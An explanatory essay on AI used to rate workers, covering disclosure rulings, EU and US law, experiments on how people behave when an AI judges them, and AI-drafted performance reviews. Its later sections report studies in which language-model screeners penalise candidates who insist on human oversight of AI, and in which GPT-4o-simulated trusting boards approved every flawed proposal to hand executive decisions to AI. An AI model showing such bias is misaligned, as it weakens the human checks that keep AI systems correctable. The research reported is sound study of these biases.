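Besides wanting to protect their trade secrets, Uber and Ola argued that disclosure would undermine their platforms' security. The court rejected the security argument, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*, but the worry remains reasonable. If a company tells drivers that its software flags any account with three cancelled trips in an hour, a dishonest driver will stop at two. The economics of partial measures implies that the better people know what counts, the more effort they can shift towards it. Even honest people may present themselves differently once they know how a system will judge them.

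One reply is that a company can tell an accused driver which trips looked suspicious and why, while keeping the exact threshold secret. This shows the driver what to rebut and tells a fraudster little they didn't already know. The Amsterdam rulings reached roughly this compromise. It would not have satisfied the Houston court, because nobody can recalculate a score from factors with aggregate weights. An independent expert with confidential access to the full system could do that recalculation.

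Secrecy also prevents less gaming than employers might hope. Some of the warehouse workers whom Cheon and Erickson interviewed found ways around Amazon's inactivity measure even though the company had not explained it to all of them. Hiding the rules keeps them from newcomers but not from well-connected workers.

It also matters what people would do with the information. A teacher who knows that observers look for clear explanations will probably prepare clearer ones, which benefits the school. This argument works for measures that capture part of the job itself, but it is weaker for fraud detection, where a cheat can hide the traces of misconduct that the software looks for and keep cheating.

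Explaining scores to workers may be worthwhile even if it helps some of them cheat. Suppose that explanations help fraudsters evade the software in the example above, so that it catches 80% of them instead of 95%. Thirty more get away. If the same explanations allow just one in ten of the 490 wrongly flagged workers to show that they did nothing wrong, 49 people keep their jobs. Whether the tradeoff is good depends on how much damage each fraudster does, which an employer can estimate before deciding how much to disclose.

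Openness may also make workers more willing to accept a rating. *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* (Jebaratnam, 2026) summarises a review of nine studies in which employees did not automatically see more accurate AI evaluations as fairer. Transparency and the chance to question the reasoning mattered more. These findings are about perceptions, and workers can be wrong about whether a process is fair.

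### The law in December 2026

An employee rated by a general-purpose AI assistant has a much weaker legal position than a platform driver. For example, a manager might ask the assistant to read an employee's messages and score the employee from one to five, then sign the result.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must still offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. The manager's signature probably takes the rating outside Article 22, unless it is as much a formality as the Kraków reviews appeared to be. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 somewhat harder to avoid in a case about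 the German credit-rating company Schufa. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. An employee could argue that the same applies when a manager nearly always adopts the assistant's number, but a court would have to extend the ruling, because Schufa's scores went to separate companies.

The GDPR's ordinary right of access is more useful here, because it applies even when a human makes the decision. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. An assistant's written assessment of an employee is very likely personal data too, so the employee can ask for a copy. The copy may reveal a mistake, but it will not necessarily show how the assistant arrived at it.

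The EU's AI Act classifies systems intended to evaluate workers, or to decide on their promotion or dismissal, as high-risk. Employers will have to inform workers before using such a system and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

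The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a human made the decision. The timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the amendment did not postpone this right. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that define those, so it is uncertain whether an employee could rely on it today.

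An AI office assistant may fall outside the high-risk category, because the classification depends on a system's intended use and developers market these assistants for general work. An employer that adopts one specifically to evaluate staff can become subject to the provider's legal duties. A manager who informally uses a single prompt to evaluate staff would be much harder to catch.

One part of the Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm, except for medical or safety reasons. Under European Commission guidance, the ban does not cover the analysis of written text. An assistant may therefore report that an employee's emails seem resentful, but it may not infer resentment from the employee's tone of voice on a call.

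The Platform Work Directive comes closest to meeting all the needs that the Houston and Amsterdam cases exposed. It covers software that supports decisions as well as software that makes them. A human must decide on any suspension or dismissal, and the platform must give written reasons, answer a request for review within two weeks, and correct or compensate for a decision that infringed the worker's rights. EU countries had to write these rules into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four did so in time (Stawiska 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by the day before the deadline (Simet and Bacciarelli 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*), and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász 2026) also lists Lithuania. A directive does not bind private companies directly, so drivers in the other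 countries generally have to wait for their own legislatures to act. The directive does not cover office employees who don't work through a platform.

No federal statute in the United States gives private-sector workers a general right to see or challenge an automated rating, but state laws cover parts of the problem. Since 2022, California has let warehouse workers request a written description of their quotas and their own recent work-speed data. Since October 2025, its civil rights rules have required employers to keep data from automated employment decisions for four years, which preserves evidence for discrimination claims. From January 2027, Californians will also be able to ask larger companies how software reached an important decision about their work, but only if the software replaced or substantially replaced human judgement. A manager's signature on the decision could therefore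 defeat this right too.

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal. It also prohibits uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. An employee dismissed because of a rating should therefore learn if an AI assistant contributed to it, and can sue if such ratings disproportionately harm a group such as older workers. If the assistant simply misread a message, however, the Illinois rules give the employee no right to have the rating corrected.

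## Two experiments on people who knew an AI would judge them

Telling workers that an AI will help judge them, as Illinois now requires, gives them a chance to question the result, but it may also change how they behave beforehand. Two research teams have tested whether behavior changes by telling some people that an AI would assess them and others that a person would. One team studied how people described themselves, and the other studied how they did a small paid job.

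### How people described themselves

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report twelve studies with 13,342 participants. They found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they believe an AI is judging them, and they call this the AI assessment effect.

In Study 1, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The researchers told a random half that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and told the rest that a person would. They kept the task vague so that it wouldn't suggest the best approach. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements such as "I would figure things out logically" and "I would go by what felt good to me".

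| | AI judge | Human judge | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical approach | 6.00 | 5.59 | 0.44 |
| Intuitive approach | 4.20 | 4.82 | −0.43 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.44 means that a random person from the AI group has a 62% chance of claiming a more analytical approach than a random person from the human group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The judge therefore made a real but moderate difference, and the two groups' answers overlapped a lot.

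Four replications with 1,424 people produced effects between 0.22 and 0.72. Study 2, with 1,166 people from a sample chosen to represent the US population, produced an effect of 0.30. People who knew more about AI, liked it more or used it more often were about as susceptible as everyone else. The effect was weaker among older people, but the researchers checked more than a dozen characteristics, so that one result could easily be a coincidence.

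Because those participants only imagined applying, the team also tested real applications. They advertised two identical event-planning jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, one with an AI assessor and one with a human. Of the 1,861 freelancers they invited, 354 applied, and 278 remained after the team removed unusable answers and people who had applied for both jobs. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The average was 4.41 for the AI-assessed job and 4.02 for the human-assessed job. The effect size was 0.25, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

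The Upwork result is weaker evidence than the laboratory studies. The team sent invitations in alternating batches and could not guarantee random assignment. Most invited freelancers also never applied, so the AI advertisement may have attracted more analytical people without changing how anyone described themselves.

Study 4 had both random assignment and a real reward. It offered 1,789 people a chance to join a research pool if they did well on a ranking task. Each person ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each attribute described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places, 26 if they take the bottom four and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median sum was 18 for people who expected a human judge and 16 for those who expected an algorithm. Moving one analytical attribute up two places is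 enough to produce that difference.

### The belief behind the effect

People seem to shift towards analysis because they think an AI values it. In Study 1, participants rated how much their judge would value analysis over intuition, and the average was 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. Participants who gave higher ratings also described themselves as more analytical.

Goergen and colleagues then tried to change the belief. In Study 5a, some participants had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong before they ranked their attributes. Their median score was 20, the same as for people with a human judge, while people who faced the algorithm without this exercise scored 18. In Study 5b, participants had to write down why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotions and intuition. They scored 21, slightly less analytical than people with a human judge,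 who scored 20.

These results support the explanation, with some reservations. Many people quit when they reached the writing exercise. In Study 5a, 196 people left the group assigned that exercise, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two, so those who stayed may have differed from the rest. The instructions in Study 5b also called the common belief about algorithms "a misjudgment", which strongly hinted at what to put first.

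Employers often say that an AI helps with the assessment but a person makes the final decision. Study 6 tested this arrangement on 2,330 people. The median score was 18 with only an AI judge, 20 with only a human judge, and 19 when an AI did the first stages and a human made the final decision. Having a human make the final decision may therefore reduce the effect, but it does not remove it.

Employers may not be able to prevent the effect by keeping quiet about the AI. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had played assessment games made by the software company Equalture. The company had not told them who or what would judge the results. Applicants who more strongly suspected an algorithm reported changing their behaviour more. The correlation was only 0.12, and it may arise because people who change their behaviour think harder about who is judging them.

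### Whether it changes who gets the job

Expecting a human judge also changes how people present themselves. In Study 3, one group described how they approached tasks without being told of any assessment. Their average analytical score, on the same 1-to-7 scale, was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human judge and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Expecting an AI therefore raised the score by 0.43, more than twice the 0.18 increase from expecting a human.

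The researchers treat people's scores without an assessment as approximately true. That is reasonable, but people may also answer carelessly when nothing depends on the answer. Some may really work more analytically for an AI, in which case their answers would be accurate predictions. The studies recorded how people said they would work but didn't check how they actually worked.

At least four days later, 1,138 of the participants answered the questions again, some of them with a different judge. Those who had both judges averaged 6.00 with the AI and 5.52 with the human. The team imagined an employer who accepts anyone scoring above 6, and calculated that 27% of all participants would pass only if an AI assessed them.

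That figure probably exaggerates the effect on hiring. The cut-off is close to the average score, so a small shift moves many people across it. People also rarely give the same answers twice, so some would cross it even with the same judge. A better estimate would subtract the people who passed only with the human judge.

The result also depends on the employer using a fixed cut-off. Suppose three candidates would score 5.5, 5.8 and 6.2 with a human judge, and each would score 0.4 higher with an AI judge. With a cut-off of 6, one candidate passes with the human and two pass with the AI. But an employer with one vacancy who picks the highest scorer would hire the same person either way. The order changes only if some candidates adapt more than others, for example because they hold stronger beliefs about what scores well with an AI.

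The studies found an average shift of about half a point or less on a seven-point scale, and none followed people long enough to see whether their personalities changed. They don't support the much broader conclusion that one of the researchers, Emanuel de Bellis, draws in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025): "We become what we believe AI wants to see: analytical, rule-compliant, predictable." The more modest, practical concern is that an applicant for a job that needs intuition, such as social work, may play down the quality the employer is looking for.

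In Study 3, people who expected an AI judge also described themselves as less creative, less willing to take risks, less attentive to ethical and social considerations and less inclined to put in effort. The last result is surprising, because few applicants would expect any judge to favor people who make less effort. It also raises the question of whether people actually work less hard for an AI.

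### Writing captions for ChatGPT

For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) recruited 208 Americans in November 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each person wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. The researchers told 105 participants, chosen at random, that ChatGPT would judge their captions and told the other 103 that a graduate student would, and neither group knew about the other.

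The criteria for both groups were that a caption should be interesting, effortful and accurate. Participants received $8 for taking part and another $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture. Captions were ranked only against others with the same kind of judge, so a more lenient judge would not have led to more bonuses.

| | Human judge | ChatGPT judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
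| Average time (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |

People writing for ChatGPT therefore wrote about 10% more in about 10% less time. Pasting, rather than a loss of care, seems to explain the time difference. Typed captions took nearly three times as long as pasted ones. If a typed caption takes 100 seconds and a pasted one takes 33, the two groups' pasting rates alone would produce averages of 93 and 87 seconds, close to the actual figures. When the researchers took pasting into account, the time difference disappeared, but the length difference remained, both for captions with pasted text and for those without.

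The researchers used pasting as a sign that someone had outside help, perhaps from ChatGPT itself, but the sign is imperfect. At the end, they offered participants $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would label any of their captions as AI-written. Of the 29 who predicted that it would, 13 had never pasted anything. One participant had only asked ChatGPT what the white umbrella in a photographer's picture was for.

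Twenty-six participants, who each pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, produced roughly three-quarters of all pasted captions. The gap between the groups is about 200 captions, which is what ten or eleven such people would produce, so the doubling could depend on the choices of a few participants. Someone who pastes one caption is also likely to paste the next, but the researchers' simplest statistical tests appear to treat all 4,160 captions as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

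The rules did not forbid pasting, and whether it counts as gaming depends on what the employer wants. The graduate students gave pasted captions higher grades, so pasting does no harm if the employer just needs good captions, but it makes the captions a much poorer measure of how well someone writes.

### Did the captions get worse?

Almog and colleagues conclude that captions of the same length were worse when their writers expected an AI judge. ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption from 0 to 9, regardless of which judge the writer had expected. An extra 100 characters was associated with about one more point from the students and half a point from ChatGPT.

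The group writing for ChatGPT wrote captions that were 22 characters longer on average, which would normally earn about 0.22 more points from the students and 0.11 more from ChatGPT. Subtracting these amounts gives the approximate difference between captions of equal length.

| Grader | Written for a human | Written for ChatGPT | Raw difference | Difference at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
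| ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 | −0.27 | −0.38 |
| Graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 | +0.10 | −0.12 |

In the raw grades, ChatGPT preferred the captions written for a human, while the students slightly preferred those written for ChatGPT. Once the grades are adjusted for length, both favour the captions written for a human.

That adjustment is a problem because the judge affected the length. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, so we can attribute a difference in their average grades to the judge. Comparing only captions of the same length can undo that similarity by matching different kinds of people. Suppose each group contains equal numbers of keen and ordinary writers, and an AI judge makes everyone in its group write 50 more characters without changing anyone's grade.

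| Writer | Length for a human judge | Length for an AI judge | Grade with either judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 250 | 300 | 6 |
| Ordinary | 200 | 250 | 5 |

The average grade is 5.5 in both groups, so the AI judge has not lowered quality. But among captions of 250 characters, those written for a human come from keen writers and score 6, while those written for an AI come from ordinary writers and score 5. Holding length constant therefore produces a false one-point drop in quality. With real writers, the error could be larger, smaller, or in the other direction.

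Length may also be part of quality. A longer caption can mention the vendor's oranges, the crowd and the weather, and the students rewarded longer captions. Holding length constant removes the credit for that detail. The adjusted figures would still interest an employer with limited space, who wants to know how good a caption is for its length. A cleaner test for that employer would require everyone to write about the same amount.

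ChatGPT's raw grades are better evidence of a decline, because they need no adjustment and were lower even though the captions were longer. But the students' raw grades, which also need no adjustment, were higher. Both differences were small, at 3% and 1% of the nine-point scale. When the researchers separated captions with pasted text from those without, the students' grades no longer differed significantly between the groups, but that comparison has the same weakness, since the judge may have affected who pasted. The experiment shows that people wrote longer captions for ChatGPT and suggests that they pasted more, but it does not establish that their work got worse.

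The researchers suspect that people writing for a human kept their captions short because they expected a human to value concise, polished writing. If so, the writers were mistaken, because the students rewarded length about twice as strongly as ChatGPT did. The researchers also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how happy a high score from their judge made them. The average was 4.41 for a human judge and 4.09 for ChatGPT. Approval from a person may therefore be a small reward in itself, although the experiment did not test whether this made anyone write better.

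### What AI grading saves

Employers might accept some distortion to save money and time. In the same experiment, grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67, while hiring the three graduate students cost $6,480 and the work took them an average of 54 hours each.

The cost ratio of about 555 to 1 overstates the saving, because it compares one AI grader with three people. A single student would have cost about $2,160. One researcher also spent a day writing and running the program that sent the captions to ChatGPT. At the students' rate of $40 an hour, an eight-hour day would add $320, and the AI would still cost less than a sixth as much as one student. The next batch would be cheaper because the program already exists.

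Grading with ChatGPT also needed some supervision. When the researchers asked it to grade all three criteria at once, it sometimes gave identical grades with the same justification, so they made a separate request for each criterion. An employer who doesn't check for this could end up with three scores that reflect only one judgement.

### Self-description and effort

Goergen and colleagues studied what people say about themselves, which is closer to an employee writing a self-assessment for an annual review. Almog and colleagues studied how people work, which is closer to an employee producing the reports or customer replies that an AI will score. A later experiment suggests that the two cases may need different remedies.

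In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (2026), Abel, Dawi and colleagues asked 1,491 American volunteers in July and August 2025 to write messages encouraging people to donate to a food bank. They told a random subset of participants that an AI would evaluate the messages, and the rest that a group of people would. Some participants could also earn money for good messages.

Volunteers who were less committed to the cause spent 36 to 40 seconds (12 to 14%) less on their message when they expected an AI judge. Committed volunteers showed no detectable change. In the whole sample, the reduction was 23 seconds with performance pay and 7 seconds without it, and neither was significant at the 5% level. Performance pay made people work longer in general, but less committed volunteers still spent less time when they expected an AI judge.

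The researchers also had 1,000 other people rate the messages from 0 to 100. Among unpaid volunteers, those who expected an AI judge scored about two points lower, which was borderline statistically significant. The gap was 3.5 points among the less committed volunteers. Among paid participants, there was no clear difference. These comparisons do not hold length constant, so they avoid the main weakness of the caption experiment. They suggest that any loss of quality is small and limited to some workers.

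Like the participants in Goergen and colleagues' studies, the volunteers expected an AI to give less weight to emotion. Abel and colleagues told one unpaid group, truthfully, that the AI would look for messages that were sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable. This group expected emotional language and anecdotes to help, even more than people with human judges did. But they did not spend more time writing, and they still thought the AI was worse at recognising a good message.

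Correcting people's beliefs about what an AI rewards stopped them from describing themselves differently for it in one set of experiments, but did not restore their effort in the other. This could be because the two changes have different causes. People choose which qualities to emphasise based on what they think the judge wants, but they may work less if they doubt that the judge can recognise their work, whatever the criteria are.

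Abel and colleagues found some support for this second explanation. When they held constant how effective people thought their judge was, the AI's effect on writing time among the less committed unpaid volunteers shrank from 41 seconds to 31. This calls for the same caution as holding caption length constant, because the judge affected those opinions too. Writing time is also an imperfect measure of effort, because people may finish sooner if they paste a message from a chatbot or if they care less.

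If an employer explains the criteria, workers may assess themselves more honestly but work no harder. To persuade them that the AI can recognise good work, the employer would probably need evidence that it does. Familiarity with AI alone did not seem to help, since frequent AI users rated the AI judge as more effective than other people did but showed no clear sign of working harder for it.

### Evidence from real applicants and software projects

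Most participants in these experiments came from Prolific and did a single short task for a stranger. They had no manager to impress, no colleagues and little to lose. An employee whose promotion depends on an AI's rating has a stronger reason to adapt. The employee can also learn what the system rewards from a year of ratings, while a participant has to guess. The caption grades also come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer model might grade differently.

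Two field studies from 2026 show what people do when more is at stake, although neither repeats the original experiments. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) invited 2,535 applicants for real technology jobs in the United States to record answers to interview questions. They randomly assigned applicants to one of two groups, telling one that an AI would evaluate the recording and the other that the hiring team would. Completion was 3 percentage points lower in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance because the margin of error runs from a drop of roughly 7 points to a rise of 1.

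The recorded format put off far more people. Only 40% completed a recorded interview, while 85% of a comparison group confirmed their interest when they just had to click a link. An AI judge therefore seems to drive away few applicants by itself. This slightly eases the worry that the Upwork advertisements attracted different kinds of people, but completion rates don't measure how applicants describe themselves once they take part.

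In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied public software projects on the website GitHub over a longer period. Programmers propose changes to a project's code, and its maintainers decide whether to accept them. In February 2025, GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, an AI that comments on proposed changes. The researchers compared 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who did not.

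In the first month, people submitted many more changes to the maintainers who used the AI reviewer. The increase soon faded, and human submissions eventually fell below the comparison group's, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising. People's changes also became smaller, adding about 14% fewer lines and altering 34% fewer files. By contrast, people writing for ChatGPT had produced longer captions, so an AI judge does not always make people produce more.

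Smaller changes are not necessarily worse, since they are easier to check. The study also can't prove that the AI reviewer caused all of these effects. Maintainers chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been adopting other AI tools at the same time. The reviewer judged code, not the people who wrote it, and a human still made the final decision. The early surge and later decline are a reason to be careful with one-off experiments, since a study that ended after the first month would have found that an AI reviewer makes people contribute more.

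## Language models that screen candidates and draft performance reviews

GitHub's AI reviewer comments on code, and a human maintainer decides what to do. Other language models now draft performance reviews of employees. The simplest turn a manager's notes into paragraphs, some also collect evidence for the review, and at least one rates the employee. The more the software does, the less a manager needs to know about an employee before signing their review.

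### What the tools do

Staff at the US bank JPMorgan use prompts to get draft performance reviews from an in-house language model. The bank tells them to treat the draft as a starting point and holds them responsible for the final text, according to FStech's *JPMorgan Chase allows staff to use in-house AI to draft performance reviews*, which cites Bloomberg. It has also told them not to use the tool to decide pay or promotion. That rule is hard to keep, because anyone who consults the review before setting a bonus will be reading the model's wording. Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews* reports that the bank hopes to cut the hours its more than 300,000 employees spend on reviews.

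Patricia Gould, head of total rewards at Citi, another US bank, told HR Dive that Citi Performance Assist gathers information about an employee from the bank's systems and writes a first draft of the manager's evaluation. The manager must then review, adjust and finalise the draft. Employees can opt out of AI in their review, but fewer than 1% have, which Gould took as a sign that they are comfortable with it. They may also be reluctant to opt out because it would make extra work for the manager who rates them.

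Meta employees use a chatbot called Metamate to help write performance reviews. It searches internal documents, messages and project summaries, then drafts self-assessments and reviews of colleagues. People Matters' *After 600 layoffs in AI unit, Meta turns to chatbot* reports that Meta has encouraged this without requiring it, and that employees decide how much of a draft to keep. One employee said the tool struggled when it lacked detail about a project. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* reports that Meta has since offered an "AI Performance Assistant" that combines Metamate with Google's Gemini.

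In October 2024, Rippling, which sells personnel software, introduced Talent Signal, a product that rates new employees on their first 90 days. Rippling's *Meet Talent Signal* says the product reads engineers' code and support agents' emails and chats, and will later read sales calls. It can label an employee "High Potential" or "Pay Attention", and it gives the manager a report with links to examples of the employee's work. Rippling says a human must still judge the quality of the signal.

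In *Can AI Do Performance Reviews?*, industry analyst Josh Bersin describes a performance-review product that he liked. The software has an employee's job level but not their age, gender or tenure. It first scores output, such as closed deals or lines of code. It then looks for behaviour that the highest scorers share and judges everyone else by it. If the best salespeople are all inquisitive, for example, it checks whether their colleagues are too. It also ranks people within a team.

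The second step can mistake a habit of successful people for the cause of their success. For example, the best salespeople may ask more questions because their customers are willing to talk. Leaving out age and gender doesn't fully hide them, since a call transcript can reveal both. The manager decides whether the employee sees the feedback, so a worker may never learn of a rating they could contest.

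### How many managers use AI for reviews

Surveys give very different figures for the use of AI in performance reviews, partly because they ask about different things. SHRM, a lobbying group for the personnel profession, found that about 13% of organisations use AI in their review process, according to Business Report's *How AI can polish performance reviews, or undermine them*. Managers may also use it without telling anyone. TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?* reported in October 2026 that 33% of 1,000 managers surveyed by Headway had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. A similar survey a year earlier put the figure at 41%.

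The highest figures for managers' use of AI come from companies that help people apply for jobs and benefit from the publicity. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports that 65% of managers use AI at work. Of those, 91% use it to assess performance and 77% to determine promotions. But Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) pointed out that a manager who asks ChatGPT to tidy up notes may give the same answer as one who asks it whom to fire. Only a third of the managers using AI for such decisions had received formal training in what it can and cannot do.

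In July 2026, ResumeTemplates.com surveyed 1,000 managers at large US companies, all of whom already used AI at work, for *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off*. Two in five said they had let AI make a layoff decision with no human review. If that is even roughly right, many managers ignore the kind of rule that JPMorgan and Citi have set.

### How a fluent draft hides weak evidence

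When a manager wrote only two vague sentences about an employee's year, a reader used to be able to guess that the manager hadn't been paying attention. Language models remove that clue. *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews* (Dellarocas, 2026) argues that managers still work from incomplete observations and subjective impressions, but AI makes all their accounts sound equally convincing.

If a manager writes "good with clients, March report late" in their notes, a model might turn this into "builds strong client relationships but would benefit from more consistent attention to deadlines". The manager recorded one late report, but the draft describes a pattern, which is harder for the employee to disprove.

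Automatically collecting more evidence doesn't solve the problem if some of it is unfair. A manager who knows that two colleagues have fallen out can discount what one writes about the other, but an AI tool may not, according to an expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks*.

The draft may also anchor the manager, meaning that people tend to stay close to the first figure or description they see, even when they try to correct it. A manager who would have called someone's year average may settle on "good" after reading a draft that calls it excellent. That manager has reviewed and adjusted the draft, as Citi requires, but the result still depends on what the draft said. Managers can reduce this risk by writing their own assessment first and using AI only to refine it, as advisers cited by Business Report recommend. However, this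 saves less time, and saving time is the main reason for using the tools.

Dellarocas would rather have AI find the evidence and leave the judging to people. A manager would ask for the memo in which an employee caught a flawed assumption, not for a paragraph about the employee's "strategic thinking". Each item would link to its source, employees would choose which items to include, and private messages would be off limits.

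This would make claims easier to check, but employees would probably leave out their failures. The search would also miss work that left no written trace, so someone who settles a dispute over lunch would get no credit for it.

### A penalty for doubting AI

Language models that screen job candidates can also reward things that have little to do with merit. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, tested whether a candidate's attitude to AI was one of them. They started with 566 real CVs that didn't mention AI, from 24 job categories. GPT-4o rewrote the opening paragraph of each CV in four ways without changing the facts.

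The "trusting" version expressed confidence in AI and automation. The "sceptical" version came from someone who knows AI well but insists on checking its output and keeping humans in charge. The "neutral" version described using AI for routine tasks, and the fourth didn't mention AI. Seven language models then chose between pairs of versions of the same CV, with each pair shown in both orders because models can favour whichever option comes first.

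Each comparison's score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so a score of 0 means no preference. GPT-4o's score of 81 for trusting over sceptical means that, if there were no ties, the trusting version won about 90% of the time. The last column of the table shows a second test, which compared different candidates for the same kind of job.

| Model | Trusting over neutral | No mention over sceptical | Trusting over sceptical | Trusting over sceptical, different candidates |
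|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15 | 9 | 51 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 13 | 81 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 54 | 55 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −34 | 58 | 56 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3 | 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2 | 62 | 45 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 16 | 21 | 53 | 4 |

All seven models preferred both the trusting version and a CV that didn't mention AI to the sceptical version. Enthusiasm mattered less than avoiding scepticism, and two models at least slightly preferred the neutral version to the trusting one. The models also usually favoured CVs that mentioned AI without criticising it over those that left it out, and GPT-4o did so even for chefs and fitness workers.

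The preference nearly disappeared when the candidates had different qualifications. In that test, each candidate appeared once with each attitude, and the same person usually won both times. The preference therefore acts mostly as a tie-breaker. It could still matter to an employer with hundreds of similar applicants, especially one that wants people who check their work.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of preference isn't always unfair, since a positive attitude to AI may be a sign of adaptability. That defence is stronger for an office job that depends on AI than for a chef's job. It also doesn't explain why a candidate who knows AI and wants to check it should lose to one who never mentions it.

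### What happened on the simulated boards

The researchers then simulated what might happen if such screening filled company boards with people who trust AI. GPT-4o played every member of several five-person boards, and each board's members shared the same attitude. Each board voted on 154 business proposals, some of which contained a fatal flaw, such as figures that didn't add up or a breach of regulations.

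The trusting and sceptical boards each approved 97.5% of the sound proposals, but the trusting board also approved 86.5% of the flawed ones, compared with 14.9% for the sceptical board. The trusting board was no more likely to approve a proposal when the researchers labelled it as written by AI, but it approved every flawed proposal to hand executive decisions over to AI systems.

The simulation is weak evidence about real boards. The sceptical members were instructed to favour manual verification, so it isn't surprising that they found more mistakes. The boards were also uniform, and the small preferences between candidates would be unlikely to produce that. The simulation does show how harmful the screeners' bias could be if people who say they check things actually do.

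### A prompt that solves half the problem

Mao and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by changing the prompt. They had the model score skills, impact and professionalism separately instead of making one overall choice, and the scores were averaged. The model recorded the candidate's attitude to AI in another field that didn't count toward the average. The results for GPT-4o were mixed.

| Comparison | One overall choice | Separate scores |
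|---|---|---|
| Trusting over no mention | 81 | 14 |
| Trusting over neutral | 37 | −11 |
| Trusting over sceptical | 81 | 54 |
| Neutral over sceptical | 79 | 78 |
| No mention over sceptical | 13 | 63 |

The new prompt removed most of the reward for trusting AI, but sceptics still lost, and they did much worse against candidates who didn't mention AI. The researchers suggest that commitment to human oversight is partly an attitude and partly a skill, and that the new prompt may have made the model ignore both. Simply telling GPT-4o to disregard attitudes to AI also backfired, raising the last score in the table to 82.

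### Models that prefer their own writing

Mao and colleagues cite research showing a related bias, in which language models prefer text that resembles their own output. In that research, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models used as evaluators recognise and favour their own writing. Laurito and colleagues (2025) found that models favour text written by language models in general.

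This preference can't explain the penalty for sceptics, because GPT-4o wrote all four versions of each CV. But it could put applicants who write their own CVs at a disadvantage, even if they are just as qualified.

A model that prefers machine-written text may be biased, or the text may be better. In the caption experiment by Almog and colleagues, human graders also gave higher marks to captions with pasted text. To separate the two explanations, an employer could ask people to rate the clarity of each CV without knowing whether a model wrote it, then check whether the model still favours its own version among equally clear CVs.

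### Tests for bias by gender, age and race

*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten language models for their views by giving each one mirrored statements, such as one favouring male managers and one favouring female managers, and recording how strongly it agreed. Across 12 languages and 43,200 answers, all ten models favoured female managers and older workers. They also preferred AI-assisted hiring to hiring by humans alone. The preferences on gender and age are the opposite of what might be expected, since language models learn from text that reflects past discrimination.

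These are opinions about groups, and a model may not apply them when it rates a person. It could agree that older workers are excellent and still mark down a CV that seems old-fashioned. Under laws that require equal treatment, a preference for women would be as unacceptable as one for men. The study's six topics did not cover race, disability or dialect.

*Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*, from the software company Workday, describes an audit of the company's tool for grading candidates. The audit used real applications for jobs in the New York area between September 2025 and February 2026. It found no evidence of disparate impact, the legal term for a rule that looks neutral but burdens a protected group more than others.

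Such audits compare groups by an impact ratio. If 40% of men and 34% of women get a high grade, the ratio is 34 divided by 40, or 0.85. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Workday's audit included only the five types of job with the most applications and left out people who hadn't stated their gender or race. The ratio also doesn't measure validity, so a tool that handed out grades at random would pass.

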